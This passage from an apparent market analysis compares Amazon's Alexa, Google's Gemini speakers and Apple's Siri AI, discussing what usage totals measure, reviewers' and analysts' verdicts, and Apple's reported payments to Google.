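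The totals also don't track how much people use the assistants. If the couple unplugged all three of their Echos, Amazon's total would still include them, and if they replaced the one in the kitchen, the total would rise by one even though they used Alexa no more than before. Apple's total includes the iPhone 14, which cannot run Siri AI.

Amazon's figure also covers a year while OpenAI's covers a week, so the two cannot be compared directly. If each of the 400 million people who used Alexa for Shopping in a year did so in only one week, and those weeks were spread evenly over the year, the weekly total would be about 7.7 million. If they all used it every week, it would be 400 million.

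EMARKETER's *Smart Speaker Users, by Brand* (2026), an independent count, covers people of any age who use a smart speaker at least once a month. Someone who uses both an Echo and a Google speaker counts under both brands, so adding the brand totals overstates the number of people who use smart speakers.

### Who do analysts and reviewers think is ahead?

Reviewers' verdicts depend largely on what they are judging. Amazon has the stronger case on hardware. In *Amazon's latest Echo smart displays and speakers reinforce Google Home's lost lead*, Schoon (2026) thought the October range would make a Google Home user jealous. *Google Home Speaker Review* described Google's speaker as "leading the pack", but found Gemini's answers about security cameras less impressive. When the reviewer asked whether the car was in the garage, Gemini repeatedly replied that it had no access to that information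 or that she needed a more expensive subscription.

In *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*, Roepel (2026) recommended Gemini because it has a free version, works well with Google's other products and runs on speakers from 2016. She did not describe any testing. Her argument about price holds only for households without Prime, and much of her comparison concerns Google's general AI subscriptions, which include features such as online storage that have little to do with a speaker.

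Opinions of Apple have depended on whether the writer focused on the phone or the home. Watson (2026), in *Siri AI's potential to rival Alexa+ is limited*, complained on the day of the June announcement that Apple had done little for the home. HomeView has since addressed part of that complaint. Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *Apple's new Siri AI aims to dominate personal assistant market* (2026), gave more weight to the devices people already own and the personal data on them. He called Siri AI "a fork in the road" because Apple was not trying to build a general chatbot.

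Ramon Llamas, a research director quoted in *Apple's New Siri AI Is Ready to Get Personal*, did not think Apple was too late, since it has often improved on products that other companies introduced first. Apple does have that history, but it is weaker evidence about Siri, because Apple introduced Siri three years before Alexa and then let it fall behind.

eWeek's *Apple’s Siri AI vs Google’s Gemini* avoided naming one winner. It recommended Siri AI to people who mainly use Apple devices or care most about privacy, and Gemini to those who do a lot of research and writing or use several kinds of device. It based this on the features Apple had announced, but Bhutani's test broadly supports it.

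Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for the technology behind Siri AI, according to Stuff, so Google can lose a speaker sale to HomeView and still earn money from the assistant inside it. An analyst quoted in *‘Apple Intelligence,’ powered by Gemini, marks a ‘major validation moment for Google’* (Liedtke, 2026) saw the agreement as proof of the quality of Google's models.
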